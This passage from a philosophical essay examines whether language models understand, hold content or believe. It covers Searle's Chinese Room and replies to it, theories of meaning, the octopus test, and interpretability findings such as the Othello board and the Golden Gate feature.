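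A version of the Korean case can arise within a single run of a model. A user might ask it to turn the laboratory's report into a dialogue between an auditor who objects to the figures and a salesman who sees nothing wrong with them. We would say that the auditor noticed the contradiction and the salesman didn't. But the same network produces both characters' lines, and information about the contradiction might be active in it even while it produces the salesman's. Whether "it" considered the contradiction depends on whether "it" means the character or the process that writes the character.

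If considering requires only that the conflict be active and affect the reply, no virtual person has to notice it. We need only the negative part of the systems reply, which is that the man's failure to notice the conflict is no evidence that his calculations did not register it.

Perlis described a person who follows rules about patterns of pixels and, without knowing it, produces brilliant chess. Perlis said that chess is being played, though not by that person in any interesting sense. Harnad denied that chess is being played, arguing that chess needs a player and that in a chess program "there is nobody home". He might also object that considering needs somebody to do it, in which case finding the right process inside a model would not be enough to show that the model considers. But a calculator can add even though there is nobody in it to do the adding, and the same may be true of registering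 a conflict.

### Intuitions about slow and strange systems

Other critics think the argument relies too much on intuition. In his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, Block wrote that the argument depends on intuitions that certain things do not think. He argued that evidence sometimes overrides intuitions, and that we might have to change our concept of understanding if we learned that some robots belong to the same natural kind as we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who recalls a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans can think.

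The philosopher Larry Hauser questions even the claim that the man understands no Chinese, since the man could be wrong about his own understanding. But people who understand a language can normally say what some of its words mean, and the man cannot. Hauser would need some sign of hidden understanding to make his suggestion more than a possibility.

Searle's argument relies on the intuitions that the man doesn't understand Chinese and that nothing else in the room does either. The intuition about the man is fairly secure, because he can compare the Chinese questions with the English ones, which he understands. He has no similar way to check whether the system understands Chinese.

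In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the use of such intuitions with a thought experiment called the luminous room. In it, someone tries to refute James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He waves a magnet, which should produce such waves, sees no light, and declares that Maxwell was wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but they are invisible because a hand can shake it only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

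The Churchlands' analogy with a magnet waved in a dark room shows that seeing no understanding in the Chinese Room is weak evidence that there is none, but it doesn't show that there is any. We know that the magnet produces slow electromagnetic waves because physicists have independent evidence for Maxwell's theory and can detect such waves with instruments. Nobody has an instrument for detecting understanding. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because they thought its program worked in the wrong way, but they objected to Searle's reason for saying so. Searle can also reply that the magnet and a lamp differ only in speed, whereas a formal program has no power except to produce its own next step. He would need to support that reply with evidence or argument from outside the thought experiment.

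Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", thinks speed itself matters to intelligence. A creature that is too slow to notice changes around it can't look after itself, and in practice it isn't intelligent, however complex it is. If he is right, a fast computer could be intelligent even if a man running the same program by hand was not.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking or consciousness. Besides, Searle's claim is about understanding, not speed of thought. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

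Maudlin seems right that speed is irrelevant to understanding, so critics cannot dismiss the room as a test merely because it is slow. But when we imagine a man taking thousands of years to produce one word of a language model's reply, the slowness may be part of why we feel that nothing there understands, and that part of the feeling should not count. Speed is also irrelevant to whether a model considered a contradiction before replying.

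### The other minds reply

Nobody has direct access to another person's understanding. We judge that other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so if a computer does just as well, it seems inconsistent to refuse it the same judgement. Searle thinks this objection deserves only a short answer. He is asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He says we can't be attributing just computation and output, because those can exist without the mental state. He adds that the sciences of the mind take for granted that minds are real and knowable, as physics does with physical objects.

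Searle is right that evidence for understanding is not the same as understanding. But his example of computation and output without understanding is the room itself, and supporters of the systems reply deny that the room lacks understanding. So his answer will satisfy only people who already accept the thought experiment.

Searle gives a fuller answer when he discusses robots. If a robot behaved just like a person and he knew nothing else about it, he would find it rational and even "irresistible" to attribute mental states to it. He would stop once he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He says we attribute mental states to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. On this view, behaviour is evidence of mental states until we learn something that defeats it. Anyone who denies understanding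 therefore has the burden of proof, which Searle thinks he meets by pointing to the program.

Searle's critics can ask why behaviour stops being evidence of understanding when a program produces it, but not when neurons do. Kurzweil observes that a brain works by changing concentrations of chemicals that have no meaning in themselves. If we had a complete account of those changes, we would not decide that our friends understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds an argument from evolution. If some of our ancestors had only behaved as though they understood, neither predators nor mates could have told them from the rest, so natural selection could not have favoured real understanding over the imitation. Searle could answer that selection favoured useful behaviour and that, in our species, understanding is how brains produce it. The other minds reply shows that we need a reason to treat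 computers and people differently, but it doesn't show that a computer understands.

Block rejects the Chinese Room argument but agrees with Searle that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence, because a machine might produce it in an unintelligent way. He imagines programmers who list everything a judge could type first in an hour-long test. For each entry, they write one reply that his Aunt Bubbles might give. They then do the same for everything the judge could type next, and so on. If the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity, the machine might answer, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." It would do as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles, but Block says it would have the intelligence of a jukebox.

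Such a machine is logically possible but far too big to build. Suppose that the judge presses five keys a second on a keyboard with 50 keys. An hour allows 18,000 keystrokes, so the number of strings the judge could type is

50¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰⁵⁸¹,

while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that could hold such a conversation would have to produce its replies in some other way. So although good behaviour is never logically sufficient for intelligence, it can rule out some of the unintelligent ways of producing that behaviour.

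### What better performance changes

When Searle wrote his paper, no program came close to the one he imagined. In 2001 the engineer Robert Damper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, dismissed the argument, saying that a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was science fiction. That objection is now out of date, but better programs do not refute Searle, because he granted from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's.

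AI systems have become much better at mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they could not multiply reliably. By December 2026 AI systems had become superhuman at solving open problems. AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, had solved dozens in a few months. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers.

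Searle could accept all of these results. If a model found a crucial step in a proof, a man with enough paper and time could have done the model's arithmetic by hand and written down the same step without knowing that it was about numbers. We would also need the premise that nothing could find such a proof without understanding it before we could conclude that the model understands. Searle denies that premise, so anyone who relies on it has to defend it.

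According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt accept that Searle refuted the claim that any program that passes a conversation test must understand. But they say he did not refute the claim that a computer can be programmed to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding. A program's performance can support this second claim, just as a student's performance can be evidence that the student understands, but it cannot settle a dispute with someone who rejects those criteria.

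Searle's view becomes harder to hold as programs perform better. We ordinarily explain a mathematician's discovery partly by saying that she understood the problem. If a program can make the same discovery with no understanding, then understanding is not necessary for that work, and the more kinds of work programs take over, the fewer are left that require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that it would be "sour grapes" to keep insisting that such systems understand nothing, and that "real" understanding would end up undetectable, causally inert and irrelevant. "Causally inert" goes too far, because understanding could still lead a human mathematician to a proof even if a machine can reach the same proof another way.

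The charge that understanding would be undetectable is harder for Searle to answer, especially since he came to link understanding with consciousness. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* points out that making consciousness a requirement makes the claim that computers don't understand impossible to rebut, because we have no way of knowing whether they have subjective experience. That does not make the claim false. But when people say that someone understands a report, they also mean that she can explain it, find its mistakes and be trusted to act on it. If Searle is right, a machine could do all of that and we still wouldn't know whether it understood the report.

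Performance matters more directly to whether a model can consider something. A system that regularly finds long, correct proofs probably has some process that keeps later steps consistent with earlier ones, because almost any other way of writing thousands of steps would produce contradictions. This is evidence that models can detect a conflict and act on it, but not that a particular model did so in a particular reply.

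Searle sets all this behaviour aside on the grounds that a program responds only to the shapes of symbols, not their meanings. If meaning can come from operations on shapes, or from the connections between those operations and the world, he loses that reason, however strongly we feel that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

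## Whether processing symbols can give them meaning

In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle explained why he thought no program could give the man understanding. He relied on the difference between syntax, which covers the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics, which covers what they mean. That the word "twelve" has six letters and comes before "samples" is a matter of syntax. That it gives the number of samples the laboratory tested is a matter of semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly as follows:

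1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Few people deny that human minds have contents, although Dennett denies that they have them in any deeper way than a machine could. The dispute is about whether programs are purely formal and whether form alone is never enough for meaning. To show that form is not enough, Searle uses the Chinese Room, in which a man has all the rules for handling Chinese symbols but doesn't know what the symbols mean. He also appeals to logic, where a logician who invents a formal language first decides which strings of symbols count as sentences and which sentences follow from which. She assigns meanings separately and can change them without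 changing the rules. For example, "Fa" could mean that Anna is French or that seven is odd.

### Recipes and cakes

As Dennett points out, a program on a shelf can't even add. A running program is a physical process in which voltages cause other voltages, and the 1s and 0s are a description that engineers find useful. The man in the room looks at a symbol, recognises its shape and finds the matching rule, but nothing inside a computer does that; its transistors just change state. So someone who thinks a computer can understand needs to explain how meaning comes from causes rather than from shapes.

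Chalmers made this point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false, because bakers make cakes by implementing recipes. The error is to apply a claim about the text of a recipe to the act of baking. Searle makes the same mistake if he applies his argument's conclusion to running computers.

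Searle can reply that a cake is crumbly because of its flour and butter, and that a cook who followed the same steps with sand would not get a cake. The parody, like the comparison with a simulated rainstorm, leaves open whether meaning depends on what a system is made of or, as with addition, only on the steps it carries out.

But the parody does weaken the claim that syntax is never sufficient for semantics. The logician's language supports the claim if it is only about strings of symbols on a page, but then nothing follows about running computers. The claim would give Searle his conclusion if it covered every physical process that a program describes, but the logician's language doesn't support that broader claim, because her symbols don't cause anything. Searle's only remaining support is the man's ignorance of Chinese, which doesn't settle what the system around him understands.

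### Could a wall run a word processor?

In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation isn't a physical fact. A voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1, so computation exists only relative to an observer. He wrote that "you can assign a computational interpretation to anything", and claimed that some pattern in the moving molecules of a wall matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. Whether someone has a thought doesn't depend on an observer, so Searle concluded that the idea that thinking is computation doesn't even have a clear meaning.

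If he were right, an observer would decide whether a language model had compared "all twelve" with "never opened three", and no one could discover by experiment whether it had.

Block and Chalmers answer that a program determines what would happen with other inputs as well as the actual one. Suppose a program compares two numbers and prints "conflict" if they differ and "fine" if they are the same. Suppose also that a wall's molecules pass through three states, which someone labels "12", "9" and "conflict". The labels match one run of the program. But the program also requires that if the second number had been 12, the result would have been "fine", and nothing about the wall makes that true. A computer running the program would have printed "fine", as anyone can check by entering 12 twice.

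The philosopher Georges Rey adds that even if physics doesn't define 1s and 0s, they don't necessarily depend on an observer. Physics doesn't define lungs either, and lungs don't depend on an observer.

This answer seems right, but it allows more than one way to label the states. Suppose an electronic component gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage means 1, but "or" if high voltage means 0. So the causal structure is a fact about the machine, but it doesn't by itself determine what the machine's states are about. Steering can show that a state affects a model's output even if people disagree about what the state means.

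### Two sources of content

Philosophers have developed two main kinds of theory about how causes could give a physical state its content. Neither requires the system to be a brain or to know that its states have content.

According to externalist theories, content comes from connections to the world. A state is about kiwis if kiwis cause it in the right way and the system uses it to register them. Similarly, a photograph is of Alan Turing because of how it was made, even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows someone else.

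These theories have to explain mistakes. If a chicken at dusk also triggers the kiwi state, we want to say the system has made an error, not that the state is about both kiwis and chickens at dusk. Ruth Millikan and others answer that a state is about whatever it has the function of registering, and that it gets this function from a history of selection. Fred Dretske thought most machines' states were like counterfeit money because they lacked the right history, but his account seems to allow real content in an artificial system that learns. SAM did not learn its restaurant script, whereas training selects a language model's internal states for their effects on its predictions.

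On internalist theories, a state gets its content from its role among other states. A state in a computer might be about kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless", which are linked to others in turn. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is a problem for these theories. He imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the word played the same role for both populations, yet Putnam argued that people on Earth referred to H₂O and people on Twin Earth to XYZ. If he is right, role alone does not determine reference. Some philosophers, including Block, have therefore combined internalist and externalist theories.

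### Robots and simulated brains

Supporters of the robot reply agree with Searle that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. But they say that a computer in a robot body, with cameras to see hamburgers and arms to cook them, could learn what the word "hamburger" means, much as a child does.

Searle answers by adding a ticker tape to the room. The digits on it come from a video camera, though the man doesn't know this, and the rule book tells him how to use them. He now has more symbols to process but still doesn't know which one means "hamburger".

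This answer assumes that if the symbols had content, the man would know it. Externalists deny this because they think content depends on how the symbols are connected to hamburgers through the robot's camera and arms. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that even if a man inside a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between its symbols and the world, it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right links were.

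Searle is partly right even if the robot reply succeeds. If a program's symbols mean nothing in a sealed room but something in a robot, then running the program isn't enough to give them meaning. The philosopher Tim Crane accepts that thinking then can't be only the manipulation of symbols. Strong AI as Searle defined it would be false, but a computer with the right connections to the world might still understand.

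The brain simulator reply fits better with theories about roles. Suppose a program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story. Each simulated neuron affects the others just as the real one does, so if roles are enough for content, the simulation has content.

Searle replaces the symbols with water pipes. The man opens and closes valves in a network laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons, and the right Chinese answer comes out at the end. Searle finds it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. But without symbols that the man fails to understand, the argument rests only on the feeling that plumbing can't think. Someone walking through a brain enlarged to the size of Leibniz's mill would have the same feeling about what they saw there.

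The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that challenges Searle's view. A disease destroys Otto's neurons one at a time, and surgeons replace each with a device that releases the same chemicals at the same times. Searle, in his room, controls the devices by radio. Otto goes on talking exactly as before. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that, on Searle's view, Otto would presumably stop meaning anything by his words at some point, although neither he nor anyone else would notice a change in what he said. That is possible, but Searle would have to explain which lost property of the neurons mattered.

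A language model doesn't simulate anyone's brain, so this reply doesn't apply to it directly. However, the Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but not about networks that work more like brains. On their view, whether a language model understands depends on what its internal states do.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is so good at finding patterns that it can eventually predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

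The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it can reply with vague praise because B used to respond to such news that way. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn this relation.

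The bear example no longer correctly predicts what such systems can do. A current language model will give usable advice if asked A's question. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes countless descriptions of bears, sticks and spears. But Bender and Koller can still say that the model has learned only what good advice looks like. Their disagreement with their critics is then no longer about performance, and they need a theory of meaning to support their claim, as Searle does.

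Many current models also train on images, so they have more to learn from than the octopus did. Searle would treat the images as more symbols, since they reach the model as digits.

### Borrowed meaning

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two cases. In the first, Luke, who is taking a logic class, has just read that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts this to a friend. In the second, some ants happen to form the same sentence in the sand. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model is more like Luke or the ants.

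Unlike the ants, Luke has said something, though it is false, since Gödel proved it. But his mistake is about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the one thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The word's history in the community Luke learned it from connects it to Peano. Similarly, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches when he says "beech", because he defers to people who can.

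Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that language models get more than form as input. The models get words with histories, and those histories may be enough to connect the models' own words to the world. The main question is then whether a model belongs to our linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language is some evidence that it does, but they leave the question open.

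Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. If "water" refers to something, its history may explain why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but this doesn't show that the word refers to anything when a language model produces it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that history isn't enough because words also need a speaker's intentions. Suppose that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and thinks she means that. We would still say that her statement was false, because she meant the animal. They think that intentions matter even for unambiguous words, since any string of marks could belong to endless possible languages and something must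 determine which one the speaker is using. They also cite Saul Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

They don't require speakers to think about any of this. An implicit intention is enough, and they say that Sita has one if her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat". They argue that language models lack even implicit intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is relevant, and because models are trained only to predict tokens. They also say that a model giving someone directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories about either place to consult.

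The point about "bat" is true of the vector that the network looks up at the start, but not of the activations in later layers. Those activations can differ between a text about baseball and one about caves, and the difference can affect what the model writes next. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, such evidence is relevant to whether a model has implicit intentions. They can reply that the later activations are also open to many interpretations. But the same problem arises for people's neurons, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a theory of content that solves it for people and not for models.

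Their claim that words always need intentions also faces a difficulty. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider a page about Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier. The name on the copies still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make them. Even if the original author's intentions carry over to the copies, that would not explain the new sentences that language models write. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can also inherit meaning. A program that replaced the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato" would produce a meaningful falsehood, because it preserves the structure of a meaningful sentence. They suggest that language models' sentences inherit intelligibility from the training text, meaning that someone could understand the sentences by the conventions of the language.

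Their account has trouble with names that a model invents. If a model sorted the laboratory's samples into groups and made up a name for one group, nobody would have used the name for that group before, so its reference could not have come from earlier use.

If any of these accounts of borrowed meaning is right, a model that writes "These two statements conflict" has produced a meaningful sentence, and in our example a true one. That doesn't show that the model understands the sentence, since the photocopier can produce Shakespeare's sentences without understanding them. Searle never denied that the Chinese sentences leaving the room mean something to the people outside.

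The contradiction is in one respect an easier case than hamburgers or bears, because the two statements are in the model's input, even though the model has no direct contact with the samples. An externalist who thinks a model's states can't be about laboratory samples could still accept that some of those states are about sentences in the report. To find out whether they are, we have to look at the model's activations.

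### What researchers have found inside

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) bring together experiments of this kind in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish between connecting different descriptions of one thing, connecting things into facts, and finding a principle behind many facts.

Their example of the first is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. A feature is a direction in the space of the model's activations. The activations moved strongly in this direction when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether as a name, an indirect description, a sentence in another language or a photograph. They reached the highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about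 its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

This is relevant to both kinds of theory. The feature has a role among the model's other states, and it responds to photographs of the bridge as well as words about it. The photographs reach the network as numbers, as Searle could still point out, but those numbers are causally connected to the bridge, which is what externalists say matters.

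The Othello network shows how a model can keep track of a changing situation. The network learned from lists of moves, which don't directly show who owns each square because a single move can flip many pieces. In one test, the researchers removed from the training data every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still produced legal moves in those games.

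Linear probes at first failed to find the Othello board in the network's activations when researchers looked for "black" and "white" pieces. Nanda and colleagues found it almost perfectly by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead, relative to the player about to move. When they edited the activations to change the represented board, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

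This result counts against Searle's claim that symbols have only the meaning that someone outside gives them. Nobody gave the network a code for "mine" and "yours", and the researchers' first guess about its code was wrong, so they had to discover which interpretation fitted. However, the fit doesn't establish that the states are about Othello rather than something else with the same structure. One version of the network learned from random computer-generated games, with no physical board, so at most its states were about positions in an abstract game.

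For principles, Beckmann and Queloz turn to a small network that learned addition on a "clock" with 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a frequency k, let ω = 2πk/113. The network used the identity

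cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

and the matching one for the sine. It then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos ω(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Wrong answers can also score well at a single frequency, so the network combined five of them, and only the correct answer scored well on all five.

No designer wrote this method, and the network wasn't looking up stored answers, which rules out one deflationary account of such networks. But this does little to weaken Searle's argument, because he already allows that an adding machine can calculate without its states being about anything.

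Beckmann and Queloz don't think language models always work in such an orderly way, and describe a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms, some of them crude. To add 36 and 59, a Claude 3.5 model combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. Models also have a mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but it can be overridden by others that respond to whether the premises sound plausible. A model might therefore represent the conflict between the two statements in one place and still write a summary that ignores it.

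### Whether Searle's defenders must give ground

In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim (2026) argues that the Chinese Room is convincing because of two premises about how AI works, and thinks that modern systems violate both. The static-symbolic premise is that a designer writes fixed rules for separate symbols, which are related only by those rules. The internal-opacity premise is that the system has no access to what it is processing, so the man in the room can't tell a question about emotions from one about geography.

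Kim argues against the static-symbolic premise by citing the Othello network and Gurnee and Tegmark's work on Llama-2, a family of language models trained only on text. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the models' activations that matched the latitude and longitude of places, and changing the relevant neurons changed the models' answers about space. Their findings also make it harder to claim that a language model has no stored information about where Jackson Heights is.

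Kim's other main evidence is that different models come to organise things alike. Write R_W(x, y) for how similar two things are in the world, and R_Z(f(x), f(y)) for how similar a model's representations of them are. A model captures the structure of the world to the extent that

R_Z(f(x), f(y)) ≈ R_W(x, y).

Researchers have mostly measured how similar one model's representations are to another's. Huh and colleagues reported that models trained on images and models trained on text become more alike as they get larger and better. Kim infers that the world is the most likely common cause of this similarity. Gröger and colleagues later found that much of the overall similarity came from the size of the networks, although things close together in one model still tended to be close together in another. People also choose what to photograph and what to write about, so the similarity may partly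 reflect our interests rather than the structure of the world.

Kim supports the internal-opacity premise with experiments in which researchers added a concept to a model's activations and the model named it about 20% of the time at best. Kim treats this as evidence that the model has limited access to its own states, not that it is conscious.

Kim replaces the question of whether a system understands with three others: how well its states capture the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has any experience. On this scheme, the room contains a conscious man, but its states capture almost none of the world's structure and it has almost no access to them, while a language model's states capture a good deal of that structure, and it has a little access to them and an unknown amount of experience. Kim doesn't claim to have refuted Searle or proved that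 language models understand.

A defender of Searle can object to that description of the room. If the man ran a language model by hand, his sheets of paper would contain the Golden Gate feature and the map coordinates, and the room would have as much structure as the model, but he would still not know any Chinese. So Kim's evidence doesn't contradict the premise that he could run the program without understanding Chinese.

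Searle does have to give up the idea that symbols are meaningless shapes that only an outsider can connect with anything. A network's operations depend only on numbers, but training can arrange those numbers so that they correspond to what the text is about, and the network uses them to produce its answers. Before language models existed, Rey made the general point that a computation's symbols can have meaning even if we can describe the computation without mentioning that meaning. Given these findings, the claim that a model responds only to form is no longer a good reason to deny that its states have content.

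The defender can still say that such states aren't content in Searle's sense. A thermostat has a state that follows the temperature and controls the heating, and Searle denied that it has beliefs. But the defender then has to say what is missing. If it is a connection to the world or a rich enough role among other states, he has accepted that a machine could have content, and he must examine each machine to see whether it does. If it is consciousness, as Searle later held, the defender can keep his conclusion, but he needs to argue both that content requires consciousness and that computers lack it, because neither claim follows from the difference between syntax and semantics.

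## When it is true that a machine believes or thinks something

Even if a language model has internal states with content, it may have no beliefs, since a road map also has content but has no beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what else a belief requires, and therefore about whether "the model believes that the report is inconsistent" can be literally true.

In his 1992 book, Searle compared three sentences. When he says "I am thirsty", he reports a state of his own that is about drinking, and philosophers call the intentionality of that state original. When he says "My lawn is thirsty", he reports no such state, because a dry lawn only behaves a little like a thirsty person. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which for Searle is no intentionality at all. When he says that the French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", he is speaking literally, but the words' intentionality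 is derived, because they mean this only through French speakers' use of them. He would say that a model's printed sentence "These two statements conflict" has derived intentionality, like the French words, and that the model itself is like the lawn.

Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality in this sense. He imagines a drinks machine in the United States that goes into a certain state whenever someone inserts a quarter. If its owners ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight, the same state comes to mean "quarter-balboa", because the machine is now used to detect that coin. Nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks our own states get their content in a similar way, except that natural selection gave them their functions. If he is right, all intentionality is derived, and we can't dismiss a machine's states for having only the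 derived kind.

Searle can answer that the machine's owners give its state a meaning because they have purposes, whereas natural selection has none. Dennett therefore needs something like Millikan's view that selection can give a state a function without anyone intending it.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict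 that it will act in a way that would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

Suppose we want to predict how a language model will respond to the laboratory's report. From the physical stance, we would have to follow the voltages in its chips. From the design stance, we can say that it will produce a probable continuation, but not which continuation is probable. From the intentional stance, we can reason that the model has read both statements and wants to give an accurate summary, so it will probably mention that they conflict. This reasoning takes a few seconds, and anyone can check the prediction.

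Dennett holds that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if its behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This is a form of interpretivism (also called interpretationism). Lederman and Mahowald state the view more exactly. A system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. To explain it well, the hypothesis must be simpler than its rivals and make accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise.

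Searle calls a door's knowledge only a useful description because he thinks the door has no state that is about anything. For him, a description could predict a machine's behavior perfectly and still be false. Dennett doesn't accept that there is a further fact, beyond successful prediction, about whether a machine has a belief. In his view, a language model has a belief if attributing it predicts what the model will do in enough situations, so he would not take "it's only a useful description" as an objection.

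That doesn't make every attribution true. Dennett points out that if astrology reliably predicted some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", but there are no such people. Similarly, if a model objected to the two statements but kept using the figure of twelve whenever anyone asked about the results, we would predict its behaviour badly by attributing to it the belief that the report is inconsistent.

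Critics worry that Dennett's account makes belief depend on the limits of whoever is doing the predicting. A being that could calculate every particle's movements could predict behavior without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replies that the patterns we describe as beliefs exist even if nobody needs them to make predictions. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order in many other ways, with the same effect on the market.

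### What must be inside

Many philosophers treat behaviour as evidence of belief but think that belief itself depends on what happens inside. Functionalism, as Block describes it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is the view that mental states can be defined by their causal roles. It avoids a well-known problem for behaviourism, which defines mental states by dispositions to behave. A person who wants an ice cream will accept one only if she knows that it is an ice cream and doesn't mind owing someone a favour. A behaviourist therefore can't say what the desire leads her to do without mentioning her other mental states, which a functionalist can include in the definition. For a functionalist, the belief that a report is inconsistent would be a state caused by two conflicting statements in it. That state would lead to an objection when combined with a desire to be accurate, or to silence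 when combined with a desire to flatter the report's author.

Functionalists hold that a machine believes something when it is in a state with the right causes and effects. That state could depend on the organisation of the whole system, with no part representing what the system believes. Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske also require an internal state that has these causes and effects and represents what is believed. Searle rejects both views because he thinks a computer could have states with all the right causes and effects and still believe nothing.

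In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions for representation from different theories and argue that language models meet all of them. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection.

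Some of their evidence is the work on Othello and maps that also supports theories of content. They add a study by Musker and Pavlick of how GPT-4 used words such as "mop". In one story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses the object. The researchers varied the reason the object was made, its structure and its use. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to structure and use than to the reason. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After examples involving only north and east, it could answer for south and west, and it could still do the task when the researchers rotated the grids.

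Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable evidence. Some researchers think the Othello network chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules, and others found that the internal models of similar networks were often incoherent. A robot vacuum cleaner also meets some of the five conditions to some degree, but they answer that language models meet them to a much higher degree. Their argument that models have representations is convincing, but a representation need not be a belief.

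Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On this account, a model that represents the conflict in the report believes there is one only if that representation, together with something like desires, guides what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein think producing text can count as acting, since a person who did everything by text would still have beliefs. They find some evidence of the right dispositions in programs that write software. These programs divide a goal into steps, run tests and change the plan when it fails.

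They leave the matter open because users set these programs' goals, most sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce only a patchwork of habits that depend on the prompt. The points about goals and memory seem weak, because an employee also takes many of her goals from someone else, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs, even if they don't last.

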